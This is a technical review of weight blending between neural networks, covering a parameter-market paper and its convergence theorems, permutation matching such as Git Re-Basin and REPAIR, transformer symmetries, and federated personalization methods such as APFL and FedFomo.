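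The small effect of matching has a simpler explanation. After the first trade, both agents hold the same network, either a blend or the better of the two models. They then start each epoch of the remaining 54 rounds from the same parameters, so their hidden units already correspond and there is little to match. The different random starts matter only for the first five epochs and the first trade, after which the procedure is close to federated learning with a tuned weight.

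### How much of the gain depends on the broker's data

The agents never train directly on the broker's data. The data affect the models through the choice of ν and the reported gain, which determines whether an agent buys. A blend's accuracy on classes missing from an agent's own data must therefore come mainly from the other agent's training.

Choosing ν well seems to need the broker's data, though. An agent that scored blends on its own examples would give only 9% of the weight to the classes it lacked, compared with half in a balanced test, and would choose too small a share of the other model. An equal average, which needs no reference set, delivered 73% of A's total gain and 64% of B's on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it left both agents worse off than if they had trained alone, and on TinyImageNet it gave B about a fifth of its gain and A none. Nearly all of the benefit on the two harder datasets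 therefore depended on a step that used data neither agent had.

The experiments leave out the comparisons needed to measure this advantage properly: a broker with a small reference set, agents that choose ν on their own held-out data, and a model trained on the broker's data. The model trained on the broker's data would probably have been much more accurate than the best blend, which reached 79.90%. ResNet20 usually reaches about 91% on CIFAR-10 when it trains on the full dataset with a longer and better-tuned run.

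In *LoRAccord* (2026), the party that merges the models has no labelled data. Several organisations fine-tune adapters on a shared public model and send them to the merging party, along with summary statistics of the inputs to the model's layers. Each organisation can then score the merging party's candidates on its own unlabelled inputs. This setting is easier in that all the adapters start from the same base model.

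Huang and colleagues don't make clear whether the broker's data overlapped the test data. In a passage about dividing up the training examples, they write that they gave the broker "full data points", which probably means the full training set. However, the plots they describe as showing testing loss have vertical axes labeled with the symbol for the loss on the broker's data. They describe no separate test set.

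If the broker held the training images, it scored blends on examples that the agents had already learned from, which favours a model that has memorised them. If it held the test images, the accuracy figures come from the same data used to choose ν. The paper does not make clear which images the broker held. The answer should be in the public code repository of Sprocket Lab, the research group behind the paper, last updated on 12 December 2023, but this report does not resolve the question.

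An overlap with the test set would probably not overturn the main result. The broker picks only one number per buyer in each round, and the test sets have 10,000 images, so the overlap is unlikely to inflate accuracy by more than about a point. That is too little to produce a gain of 8 to 12 points, but it is as large as some of the gains from matching.

### Layers, timing and a third agent

Huang and colleagues also let agents trade only some of a network's layers, which would suit a buyer with a small budget. They used five-layer networks on MNIST, with layer 0 closest to the input.

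| Layers traded | A's accuracy (%) | B's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.29 | 72.54 |
| 3 and 4 | 66.28 | 71.98 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | 70.73 | 73.36 |
| 0, 1 and 2 | 74.76 | 74.16 |
| 0 and 1 | 78.86 | 79.82 |
| All five | 86.96 | 86.96 |

Buying layers near the input helped more than buying layers near the output. But buying layers 0 and 1 worked better than buying 0, 1 and 2, and A finished five points worse after buying the last two layers than after buying nothing. A buyer accepts a trade when it lowers the loss in that round, which does not guarantee a better model at the end of training. These results come from single comparisons, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact order.

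In the timing experiments, agents benefited immediately whether they began trading after epoch 10, 20, 30 or 40, and those who started earliest had the best final results. Trading every epoch worked better than trading every seven or ten epochs. Between trades the loss rose again, because training on unbalanced data made each agent's model worse on the classes with few examples in that data.

The same thing probably explains the results of delayed trading. In that experiment, A trained alone for ten epochs and then traded for fifty, while B trained alone for five, traded for fifty and trained alone for the last five. A reached 88.78% on MNIST and 78.41% on CIFAR-10, and B reached 82.51% and 73.40%. Both agents still beat their scores without trading, but B seems to have lost several points of its gain from trading when it went back to training alone on its skewed data.

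Agents with less data gained more. When Huang and colleagues varied the share of examples that agents had for their weak classes from 10% to 80%, test loss improved most at 10%, by 51.5% for agent A and 45.1% for agent B.

Adding a third agent did not reliably improve the market. Agent C had 10% of the examples for the middle classes (3 to 7 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 50 to 149 on TinyImageNet). On every dataset, all three agents scored higher with trading than without it. On MNIST, though, A reached 82.29% and the other two 77.08%, compared with 86.96% in the two-agent market, and C gained only 0.7 points over training alone. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies were between 76.8% and 79.5%, slightly below the two-agent result. On TinyImageNet A and B each did slightly better than in the two-agent market.

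### What Theorem 5.1 guarantees

The main theorem covers a one-sided market, where A always has the better model and never buys, and B buys in every round. It assumes that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient cannot change faster than some constant Λ times the distance moved, that all the data come from one distribution, and that B's step size η is below 1/Λ. Let D be the difference between B's starting loss and the lowest possible loss, and let δ be the smallest expected gain-from-trade in any round. Then B reaches a point where the size of the gradient is at most ε after

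T ≥ 2D / (ηε² + 2δ) rounds with trading, and

T ≥ 2D / (ηε²) rounds without it.

A small gradient means that training has nearly levelled off. Huang and colleagues conclude that trading improves the convergence rate from 1/ε² to 1/(ε² + δ), and to 1/ε when δ is at least proportional to ε.

The proof adds up the progress in each round. A gradient step lowers the loss by at least η/2 times the squared size of the gradient, and the purchase lowers it by at least δ more. Over T rounds the total reduction cannot be greater than D, so

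(η/2)·T·ḡ² + T·δ ≤ D,

where ḡ is the smallest gradient size reached so far. Solving for ḡ gives the theorem.

This inequality also limits δ. Since T·δ cannot exceed D, the minimum gain has to shrink at least as fast as 1/T as the number of rounds grows, and treating it as a constant is misleading. Write s for T·δ/D, the share of the removable loss that the minimum gains account for. The theorem then becomes

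T ≥ (1 − s) · 2D / (ηε²).

If trades remove half of the loss, B needs half as many rounds. For any fixed s below 1, the rate is still 1/ε². The faster rate of 1/ε appears only as s approaches 1, when purchases account for almost all of the reduction in loss and B's own training for almost none.

For example, let D = 2, η = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. Without trading, the guarantee needs 4,000 rounds. A minimum gain of δ = 0.0005 per round cuts that to 2,000, and the gains over those rounds add up to 1, half of D. Raising δ to 0.01 cuts it to about 190 rounds, but the purchases then remove 95% of the loss. The gain could stay at 0.01 for at most 200 rounds, because no loss would then be left to remove.

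Using the minimum also makes the theorem weaker than necessary. Gains normally shrink as models converge, so the smallest gain may be close to zero even if early trades helped a lot. The proof uses the sum of all the gains, G, before replacing it with T·δ. Keeping the sum gives T ≥ 2(D − G)/(ηε²), so B does not have to train away loss that its purchases have already removed. The theorem assumes these gains, though, and does not show that a market will produce any.

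The proof has two further gaps. It treats the expected gain on the broker's data as equal to the expected gain on new data. That would be correct for a blend chosen in advance, but the broker chooses the ν that scored best on those data, so the measured gain is too high on average. The proof also takes the gradient step on the broker's loss, whereas in the market B takes it on its own data. A step that lowers the loss on B's examples may raise it on new ones, and the proof doesn't account for this overfitting.

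### Linear regression

The linear experiments test the market in the setting where the theory should fit best. Each model had 1,000 parameters. Agent A had 500 examples with exact labels, agent B had 800 with noisy labels, and the broker had 10,000 examples and knew the true parameters. A's test loss was 42.84% lower than that of an agent with the same data that did not trade, and B's was 23.88% lower by the same comparison. A led for the first half of the 100 rounds while B kept buying from it, and B took the lead near the end.

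The agents have 500 and 800 examples, too few to determine 1,000 parameters. The broker has 10,000 noiseless examples, so it could recover the true parameters with an ordinary least-squares fit, without any market.

Huang and colleagues also used linear regression to test trading between agents with different tasks. They moved the two agents' true parameters further and further apart and measured how much agent A gained over an agent that did not trade. A gained at every distance, and most when the tasks were closest. But linear regression is the easiest case for blending. It has no hidden units to match, and its loss along the line between two models is exactly a parabola, so a barrier cannot occur. The result is therefore weak evidence about neural networks that companies have trained for different purposes.

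In a pricing test on the regression data, sellers worked from a lower bound on the buyer's gain, so the prices differed from those the agents would have agreed on if each seller had known the buyer's valuation.

For linear models the paper has a second convergence theorem, which again measures the gain as a ratio of squared distances to the true parameters. The theorem depends on the condition number ρ, the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX divided by the smallest, where X is the matrix of B's inputs. A large ρ means that the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others. The loss on B's data lies between the smallest and the largest eigenvalue times the squared distance to the true parameters, so a trade with gain ratio δ′ divides the loss by at least δ′/ρ. Without trading, the paper's bound for gradient descent divides the loss by (ρ + 1)/(ρ − 1) per round. Trading therefore has the better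 guarantee only if

δ′ ≥ ρ(ρ + 1)/(ρ − 1)

in every round, a condition that Huang and colleagues state themselves. For ρ = 10 this is 12.2, so each purchase must bring B about 3.5 times closer to the true parameters. For ρ = 100 it is 102. No value of ρ brings the requirement below 5.8.

Gains like these are hard to sustain. If the two agents' errors are unrelated, they point in perpendicular directions, and the best blend of two equally good models halves the squared error, a gain ratio of 2. A ratio of 12.2 would then require B's squared error to be more than eleven times A's. That could happen in the first round, but the purchase leaves B with a model at least as good as A's, so the gap is gone by the next round. Only errors that point in nearly opposite directions could keep the ratio that high.

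The standard result for gradient descent with an exact line search is also stronger than the paper's. It divides the loss by the *square* of (ρ + 1)/(ρ − 1), which raises the requirement for ρ = 10 from 12.2 to 14.9.

The theorem does not apply to the paper's regression experiment either. It requires XᵀX to have no zero eigenvalues and the labels to be exact. B's labels are noisy, and it has 800 examples for 1,000 parameters, so at least 200 eigenvalues of its XᵀX are zero.

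Trading may still help linear models. The proof leaves out the progress that B makes by gradient descent, so its guarantee is looser than it needs to be. A smaller gain ratio can also speed up training, and the experiment suggests that it does. But the theorem gives no realistic condition under which the market is provably faster.

### Replication and scale

No one seems to have independently replicated these experiments. Sprocket Lab's listing shows no forks of the code (copies that other developers make to build on it). The closest later market, by Shen and colleagues, does not cite the paper or blend a buyer's model with a seller's.

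That work is useful here mainly as a warning about simulated gains. In simulation, the market saved 72.4% of the cost of fine-tuning from the base model, while with real models it reduced training steps by 8.5%. The two figures have different baselines and cannot be compared directly, but Shen and colleagues treat the smaller gain as the main evidence of practical benefit.

Huang and colleagues motivate their market with the cost of training large models, such as the roughly $1.3 million for one training run of T5, an 11-billion-parameter language model. Their largest network is about 40,000 times smaller than T5, so the claim that parameter markets could reduce the cost of large-scale training is a conjecture. I expect at least two parts of the design to cause problems at T5's size.

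One problem is the broker's workload. Huang and colleagues argue that testing takes much less computation than training, but this depends on the size of the reference set. A training pass takes about as much computation as three evaluation passes, so one epoch for both agents takes roughly as much as 3.3 evaluations of the full dataset. If the broker held that dataset and ran an eleven-point grid search after each epoch, it would do more than three times as much computation as the two agents combined. A small reference set would avoid this.

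Trading in these experiments was also more frequent than it would probably be between competing companies. The image classifiers' parameters were traded 55 times, and accuracy depended on how often they were traded. Developers of large language models make few passes over their data, and competing companies are unlikely to exchange complete models every few days. They would more plausibly trade once, after long separate training runs. Neuron matching matters most in that case, but the experiments test it only in the first round of trading, after five epochs.

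## Blending models trained from different random starts

If two companies each train a network from scratch and exchange weights only once, after training, a plain average of the weights will usually be useless, even if both networks are accurate. Hidden units learn to respond to features, but which unit in a layer learns which feature depends on the random starting values. Unit 7 in one network may respond to the same feature as unit 212 in the other, while averaging combines the weights of unit 7 in the first network with those of unit 7 in the second.

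### Why the order of hidden units is arbitrary

A hidden layer takes a vector z and computes σ(Wz + b), where the non-linear function σ acts on each unit separately. The next layer multiplies the result by a matrix V. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replace W with PW, b with Pb, and V with VPᵀ. The next layer then computes

VPᵀσ(PWz + Pb) = VPᵀPσ(Wz + b) = Vσ(Wz + b),

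because PᵀP is the identity matrix. The network's parameters have changed, but its output is the same for every input.

The units in a layer of n units can be ordered in n! ways. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) calculates that a network with three hidden layers of 512 units each has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ equivalent versions.

Two hidden units are enough to show the damage. Let relu(t) be t when t is positive and 0 otherwise, and let network A compute

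f(x) = 3·relu(x) + 1·relu(−x).

Network A has incoming weights (1, −1) and outgoing weights (3, 1). Network B has the same two units in the opposite order, so its incoming weights are (−1, 1) and its outgoing weights are (1, 3). The two networks give the same output for every input, but a blend of their weights computes a different function.

| Mixing weight ν | Output for x = 2 | Output for x = −2 |
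|---|---|---|
| 0 (A alone) | 6 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 (B alone) | 6 | 2 |

At ν = 0.5, the incoming weights cancel, so the network returns zero for every input. If the broker first swaps B's units, B's weights are identical to A's and every blend returns 6 and 2.

### How much training two networks must share

Starting from the same random values does not always prevent a barrier. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained two copies of one network on the same images, each with its own random image order and random image alterations. They measured the error of 30 evenly spaced blends of the two copies. They called two networks linearly mode connected if the highest error among the blends was less than two percentage points above the average error of the two networks.

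When the copies separated before any training, only the smallest network passed this test. For all the others, the error on the line between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. The researchers then trained the networks before copying them, and found how much training each network needed for its copies to stay connected.

| Network | Dataset | Shared training needed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | None |
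| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet (large photograph collection) | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

Copies that separate later also have less time to drift apart. To rule this out as the explanation, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks for a full-length run after the split, and the results barely changed. The state of the network at the split seems to be what matters. Agents in the parameter market shared much more training than this, since they held the same network after their first trade.

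### Matching the hidden units

Networks with no shared training need their neurons matched before they are blended. Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that ordinary training of sufficiently wide networks almost always leads to solutions that can be connected without a loss barrier once their neurons are suitably reordered. They called the conjecture bold and presented their experiments as failed attempts to refute it.

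Their evidence was inconclusive. They compared barriers between separately trained networks with barriers between randomly reordered copies of one network, and a statistical test found no difference. Ainsworth and colleagues point out that this result would also be expected if there were barriers everywhere. Failing to find an order that removes the barrier cannot refute the conjecture either, because no one can try all 10³⁴⁹⁸ orders.

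*Git Re-Basin* provided a fast way to find good reorderings. Its weight-matching algorithm looks for the order of B's units that makes B's parameters as close as possible to A's, which is the same as making their dot product as large as possible. Finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers, so the algorithm handles one layer at a time:

1. Start with B's units in their existing order.
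2. Choose a hidden layer and hold the order of all the others fixed.
3. Score every pairing of a unit in A with a unit in B. The score is the dot product of their incoming weights plus the dot product of their outgoing weights.
4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder B's layer to match. This is a linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly.
5. Go through the other hidden layers in random order, and repeat the whole pass until nothing changes.

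In the two-unit example, pairing A's first unit with B's first scores 1·(−1) + 3·1 = 2, and pairing it with B's second scores 1·1 + 3·3 = 10. A's second unit scores 2 with either of B's units. Keeping the order gives a total of 4 and swapping gives 12, so the algorithm swaps the units.

Weight matching needs no data. It took 3 seconds for the network with three layers of 512 units, 33 seconds for a ResNet50, and 194 seconds for a ResNet20 with 32 times the usual width. Ainsworth and colleagues also tested activation matching, which pairs units that respond similarly to the same inputs, and a method that learns the order of the units by lowering the loss of the halfway blend. Activation matching performed about as well as weight matching, while the learned order performed slightly better but took far more computation.

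All three methods removed the loss barrier on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it between very wide ResNet20s, the first such result for separately trained ResNets, but not between ResNet20s of normal width. On ImageNet, weight matching cut the barrier between two ResNet50s by 67%. It also failed for networks early in training and for some learning rates.

Reordering units within layers can't fix every mismatch. Ainsworth and colleagues built two networks by hand, each with two hidden layers of two units, that label points on a plane by whether x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0. One tests x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, and the other does the reverse. Both label every point correctly, but all four reorderings leave a barrier because the matching features are in different layers. This example doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only networks that ordinary training produces.

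A market with many sellers would also need to match each pair of models separately. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) found that the best reordering of neurons varied widely from pair to pair, which gives little support to the idea that one reordering per network would work for every network it is blended with.

### Collapsed activations and REPAIR

Matching often fails in deeper networks even when it pairs the units well. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, traced this to the size of the signals inside the blend. A unit in the first layer of a blend outputs, before the non-linear step, the weighted average of the two original units' values. If those values have the same variance and a correlation of r, the variance of the average is

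Var(blend) = [1 − 2ν(1 − ν)(1 − r)] · Var(original).

Matched units typically had a correlation of about 0.4, so a half-and-half blend loses 30% of the variance, while a blend at ν = 0.1 loses only 11%. The formula is exact only for the first layer, but Jordan and colleagues expected the variance losses to compound with depth, and their measurements were consistent with this. In the last layers of a blended 35-layer network, the units' outputs barely changed from one input to another.

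The REPAIR correction rescales and shifts each unit's output in the blend so that its mean and standard deviation equal the weighted averages of the two original units' values. It measures the blend's own statistics by passing about 5,000 training examples through the blended model. The rescaling can then be folded into the weights, which leaves the architecture unchanged.

| Matched networks, half-and-half blend | Accuracy before REPAIR (%) | Accuracy after REPAIR (%) |
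|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0 | 94.1 |
| ResNet20, 8× width, batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 32.3 | 94.4 |
| ResNet20, 8× width, layer normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 90.3 | 93.2 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | below 1 | 56.5 |
| ResNet50, double width, ImageNet | below 1 | 64.2 |

The ResNet18 blend scored close to the original networks' 95.5%, so little of the barrier between them remained. On ImageNet, the ResNet50 blend still scored about 20 points below the original networks.

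The two ResNet20 rows show why earlier studies disagreed about whether matching was enough. Ainsworth and colleagues replaced batch normalisation with layer normalisation, which limits the collapse by rescaling the signals for each input. Batch normalisation's running statistics are wrong for a blend, and in networks with batch normalisation after every convolutional layer, recomputing them provides most of REPAIR's benefit.

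REPAIR also makes the search for ν slower, because each candidate blend needs its own statistics. Jordan and colleagues give an approximate version that measures the two original networks once and then computes the correction for any ν. This version worked for plain networks on MNIST but not for ResNet50 on ImageNet.

With the correction, a blend of separately trained networks could beat both originals. Jordan and colleagues trained one network on 80% of the images for half of CIFAR-100's classes and 20% for the other half, and a second network on the remaining images. Many blends were clearly better than either network, and the best, at ν = 0.3, had a test loss of 1.30. Ainsworth and colleagues had reached 1.73 in a similar experiment, also at about 0.3. The two sets of training data mirror each other, so if the loss along the line between the networks were a parabola, the best blend would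 be near 0.5 unless one network was much better. Since the best blend was at about 0.3 in both experiments, the loss probably still rose somewhat towards the middle of the line.

### What a search for ν returns when a barrier remains

When the loss rises from both ends of the line between two models, the lowest point is the better of the two originals, and a grid search finds it. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.50, model B has 0.60, and the halfway blend guesses at random among ten classes, for a loss of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. Averaging the models equally would raise either owner's loss by at least 1.70 nats. Tuning the blend weight avoids that increase, but the result is no better than A.

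A parameter market would still let B replace its model with A's, but blending would contribute nothing.

The faster search methods from the first section need a safeguard here. Fitting a parabola to the three losses gives c = 4(0.50 + 0.60 − 4.60) = −14, so the formula for the best weight gives the parabola's maximum, at 0.507. A broker should check that the curvature is positive before using the formula, and otherwise choose the better endpoint. The result of gradient descent also depends on where it starts. In this example, it moves towards A from ν = 0.5, but from a point close to B it ends at B, the worse model.

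Networks that match imperfectly can have small dips in loss near both ends of the line between them, with a hump in between. *BUMP*, whose decoy experiment the first section described, measures these dips as peaks in accuracy. The peaks are close to the original models, at around ν = 0.1 and ν = 0.9, although the paper's name refers to a peak in the middle of the line.

At each of several widths, the researchers trained 100 ResNet-20s on CIFAR-10, grouped them into 50 pairs and aligned each pair with weight matching. They compared each blend near an endpoint with the original model at that endpoint. They either fixed ν in advance using the training images or picked the best ν for each pair on the test images themselves.

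| Change in accuracy (points) | Matched, ν fixed in advance | Matched, ν chosen on test set | Unmatched, ν fixed in advance | Unmatched, ν chosen on test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× width | +0.053 | +0.087 | −0.041 | +0.038 |
| 8× width | +0.118 | +0.164 | −0.041 | +0.051 |
| 16× width | +0.181 | +0.227 | −0.073 | +0.056 |

For the unmatched pairs, which have a barrier between the two models, accuracy fell slightly after tuning with ν fixed in advance. The gains in the last column come from choosing whichever blend happened to score best on the test images, and they can't be negative because the search includes the original model.

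With matching, blending at 16× width raised accuracy by about 0.18 points, or 18 more correct answers per 10,000 images. This gain was consistent across pairs but too small to be worth much to a buyer. Weaker models gained more, up to 0.73 points for the same networks after 60 of their 250 training epochs. At normal width, the gains were negligible.

Matching did not always help. For a simpler network without residual connections, pairs at 4× and 8× width gained slightly more without matching than with it when ν was fixed in advance, and at 16× width the gains were about equal.

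*BUMP* also compares blended weights with blended outputs for the 16× networks. For this comparison, the researchers split the test images in two, chose the mixing weights on one part and measured accuracy on the other.

| Accuracy (%) | After 60 epochs | After 250 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 89.97 | 94.95 |
| Blended weights | 91.27 | 95.16 |
| Output ensemble (averaged logits) | 92.37 | 95.79 |
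| Ensemble of the blend and model B | 92.61 | 95.85 |

For fully trained networks, the blend achieved about a quarter of the ensemble's improvement with half the compute at inference. For networks trained for 60 epochs, it achieved about half of the ensemble's improvement. Combining the blend with model B was slightly better than an ordinary ensemble, by 0.06 points after full training, but like the ensemble it needs two passes per input.

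The blend does not seem to copy B's answers. Of the roughly 60 images per 10,000 that the blend labelled correctly but A did not, its label matched B's top choice for 41 and an unrelated third network's for 39. All these networks had trained on the same data, though, and a seller whose data covered other classes would have more to contribute.

### Very wide networks and different training data

Matching makes the two networks' units as similar as possible. In extremely wide networks, blending can instead work because the two sets of units hardly interfere with each other. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) showed that such networks can be connected without reordering their units, provided that the blend's logits are rescaled. Plain networks needed 8,192 units per hidden layer, and VGG-11, an 11-layer image network, needed 16 times its normal width.

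Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, explain the mechanism. If A's weights give zero when applied to B's signals, and the reverse, then each layer keeps the two computations apart and multiplies A's part by 1 − ν and B's part by ν. After L layers, the blend's logits are approximately

(1 − ν)ᴸ · (A's logits) + νᴸ · (B's logits).

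This is an output ensemble, but its weights change sharply with ν. With 11 layers, B gets about 1% of the total weight at ν = 0.4 and about 10% at ν = 0.45. On an eleven-point grid, B's share would jump from about 1% to 50% in a single step, so a search would need much finer steps around ν = 0.5.

The blend's logits also shrink, to about a thousandth of the original models' average at ν = 0.5 with 11 layers. The blend may choose the right labels while giving every class nearly the same probability, so its loss is high enough to look like a barrier. A broker who scored blends by raw loss would return an original model and miss a useful blend. Temperature calibration fixes this by dividing all the logits by one constant, fitted on data, before scoring.

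Ito and colleagues reorder units to reduce the interference, which makes the effect appear in narrower networks. They then add the two models' weights instead of averaging them, which keeps the logits from shrinking. The sum is twice the halfway blend, so it is not itself a blend. The method successfully combined a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, and two networks trained on different halves of CIFAR-10's classes. Weight matching performed poorly in both cases. A buyer has the most to gain in such cases, because the seller's model can do something the buyer's cannot.

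### Transformers and language models

Reordering units is not enough for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. Their layers pass information through a residual stream, a vector that each layer reads from and adds to. If every layer that writes to the stream applies the same rotation, and every layer that reads from it applies the reverse, the network's output stays the same. Two separately trained transformers may therefore differ by a rotation that no reordering can undo.

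*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists several more such symmetries. Attention heads, which work in parallel to select relevant parts of the input, can swap places. Within a head, a matrix applied to one set of weights can be cancelled by its inverse applied to another.

According to *BUMP*, *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) was the first to connect separately trained transformers along a straight line, using a wider class of symmetries than reordering. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) developed weight matching for models that send each input to a few of many specialised subnetworks.

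Li and Shen extended the approach to larger models. They used weight matching to choose the order of heads and hidden units, then adjusted the rotations and other continuous transformations by gradient descent to lower the loss of the blends. They transformed both models, whereas earlier methods transformed one to fit the other. The barrier on encyclopedia text was close to zero for language models with 160 million parameters. A small barrier remained for language models with billions of parameters. For ViT-L, an image transformer, accuracy on ImageNet stayed above 69% along the whole line.

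This kind of matching uses data, so a broker would need to do it with examples outside the reference set. Otherwise the blends would have an unfair advantage over the original models, whose scores the matching does not change.

Li and Shen's main results concern the height of the barrier, but even without a barrier, the line between two models may contain no blend that beats the better one. If a small barrier remains, a search for ν would probably still end at or near one of the original models.

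## Federated learning: clients that choose how much of each other's models to take

Blending works far more reliably between models that share a starting point, and federated learning gives its participants a new one in every round. It trains a model on data that stay where people or organisations created them, for instance on phones or in hospitals. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced it with an algorithm named Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. In each round, a central server sends its current model to a random selection of the participants, the clients. Each client trains the model further on its own data and returns the new parameters. The server then replaces its model with the average

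θ ← Σₖ (nₖ/n)·θₖ,

where nₖ is the number of examples that client k holds and n is the total. A client with 300 of 1,000 examples gets a mixing weight of 0.3, however good or bad its model is.

McMahan and colleagues justified the averaging step with a test on two networks, each trained on its own 600 handwritten digits. An equal blend of the two had a much lower loss on the full training set than either network, but only when both had started from the same random weights. In the main experiments, FedAvg needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than sending a gradient to the server at every step.

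### Why one average can serve clients badly

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2020), in *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning*, give a simple case in which no shared model works. Two clients have the same numbers, but one labels the positive numbers 1 and the negative numbers 0, and the other does the opposite. A classifier with a single threshold can label either client's data perfectly, but every such classifier gets half of the pooled data wrong. They also give the practical example of a phone keyboard completing "I live in the state of", where a single model would suggest the same state to everyone.

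A client that trains alone avoids this problem but has little data. In the bounds that Mansour and colleagues use, a local model's excess loss shrinks with the square root of the client's number of examples. The global model's excess loss shrinks with the square root of the number of examples from all clients, but it also includes a term for the mismatch between the client's data and the pooled data. More data from the same clients does not remove this term.

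A single shared model can fit clients poorly when their data differ. In *Personalized Federated Learning with First Order Model Optimization*, Zhang, Sapra and colleagues (2020) gave each of 100 clients images from only two of CIFAR-10's ten classes. FedAvg, which trains one shared model, reached 53.1% accuracy on the clients' own test data, while clients that trained alone reached 85.4%.

### Mixing a local model with the global one

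The simplest remedy is for each client to blend the global model w with its own local model v. *Adaptive Personalized Federated Learning* (APFL; Deng, Kamani and Mahdavi, 2020) uses the blend (1 − ν)·w + ν·v, where ν is the local model's share. The client takes gradient steps to improve w on its own data, and separate steps on v to lower the loss of the blend. It also adjusts ν by gradient descent, as described in the first section. The server averages only the clients' copies of w.

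APFL computes the gradient for ν on training examples, so it has no reference set. Training loss favours the local model, which has already fitted those examples. Results on CIFAR-10, with 100 clients holding two classes each, show the difference between the two measures.

| Mixing weight ν | Training loss | Validation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.154 | 89.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.113 | 88.74 |
| 0.75 | 0.103 | 89.04 |
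| Learned | 0.101 | 88.87 |

The learned weight gave the lowest training loss, but the fixed weight with the highest training loss gave the best accuracy. The four accuracies were within 0.6 points of each other, so the choice of ν hardly mattered. This is probably because v is trained to make the blend good at whatever ν the client uses, and can compensate for a poor choice. Blending itself helped a lot. The global FedAvg model scored 32.5%, or 83.2% after each client fine-tuned it.

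Deng and colleagues also derive a best ν in theory. They bound the blend's loss on the client's distribution by

2(1 − ν)²·G + 2ν²·R.

G grows with the global model's loss and with the distance between the client's distribution and the average one. R grows with the lowest loss a local model could reach and shrinks as the client gets more data. The bound is lowest at ν* = G/(G + R). With G = 0.6 and R = 0.3, ν* is 2/3.

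A client cannot use this formula, because it does not know how far its distribution is from the average. The bound also does not show that blending beats the better of the two models, because its minimum is 2GR/(G + R), the harmonic mean of G and R, which always lies between them. In the example it is 0.4, which is worse than R alone. The theorem also covers a mixture of the two models' predictions, while the algorithm blends their weights, which is not the same for neural networks.

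Mansour and colleagues mix the two models' outputs rather than their weights, so the models may have different architectures. Each model returns a probability for each class, and the client uses λ times the local model's probabilities plus 1 − λ times the global model's. In their algorithm, MAPPER, a client tries several values of λ, trains a local model to suit each one, and keeps the λ and local model with the lowest loss on its own data. The server then updates the global model to work well in that combination.

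Their bound limits how far the learned combination can fall short of the best possible one, averaged over clients. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most

2Λ·[√((d_c/m)·log(em/d_c)) + √((d_l·p/m)·log(em/d_l))] + 2√(log(1/δ)/m).

Here m is the total number of examples, p is the number of clients, Λ is a limit on how fast the loss can change, and d_c and d_l measure the capacity of the global and local models. The second term is small only if the average client has many more examples than d_l. Mansour and colleagues note that a typical keyboard user has hundreds of examples while the model's capacity is in the millions, so the bound gives no useful guarantee in that case. The bound also doesn't depend on λ, and Deng and colleagues object that it therefore cannot show any advantage from mixing.

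In an experiment on handwritten characters from 2,500 writers, MAPPER raised the accuracy of the FedAvg model from 84.3% to 90.0%. Simply fine-tuning the global model on each client's data also gave 90.0%.

### FedFomo: weighting other clients' models by measured improvement

A client may have more in common with a few other clients than with the average of them all. Zhang and colleagues' method, FedFomo, lets the client find those few by testing their models. The server stores the clients' models separately and sends each client several of them, five or ten in the experiments. The client holds back 20% of its data as a reference set and scores each model it receives on that set.

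Let θ_old be the client's model from the previous round, and let L be the loss on its reference set. The raw weight of model n is its improvement in loss divided by its distance in parameter space:

wₙ = (L(θ_old) − L(θₙ)) / ‖θₙ − θ_old‖

The client sets negative weights to zero, divides the rest by their sum to get final weights wₙ*, and updates:

θ_new = θ_old + Σₙ wₙ*·(θₙ − θ_old)

If no model improves on θ_old, the client keeps θ_old. The client's own newly trained model is also a candidate, so it gets no weight if local training raised the reference loss.

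Suppose that θ_old has a loss of 0.80 and the client is considering three models.

| Model | Loss | Distance from θ_old | Raw weight | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client's newly trained model | 0.70 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| A helpful model | 0.50 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.6 |
| A harmful model | 1.10 | 3 | −0.10 | 0 |

The final weights add up to one, so θ_old cancels out of the update and the client adopts 0.4 of its own new model plus 0.6 of the helpful one. FedAvg would have given the harmful model a third of the weight if all three clients had equal amounts of data.

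Zhang and colleagues derive the rule by treating the mixing weights as parameters and taking one gradient step on them. Computing the slope of the loss towards model n would normally require a backward pass, so they replace the slope with the difference L(θₙ) − L(θ_old), as if the loss changed linearly between the two models.

To limit downloads, the server keeps a running total of the raw weights that each client has given each model, and sends each client the models with its highest totals. In the experiments, the server initially sent a random model 30% of the time so that clients could discover new partners.

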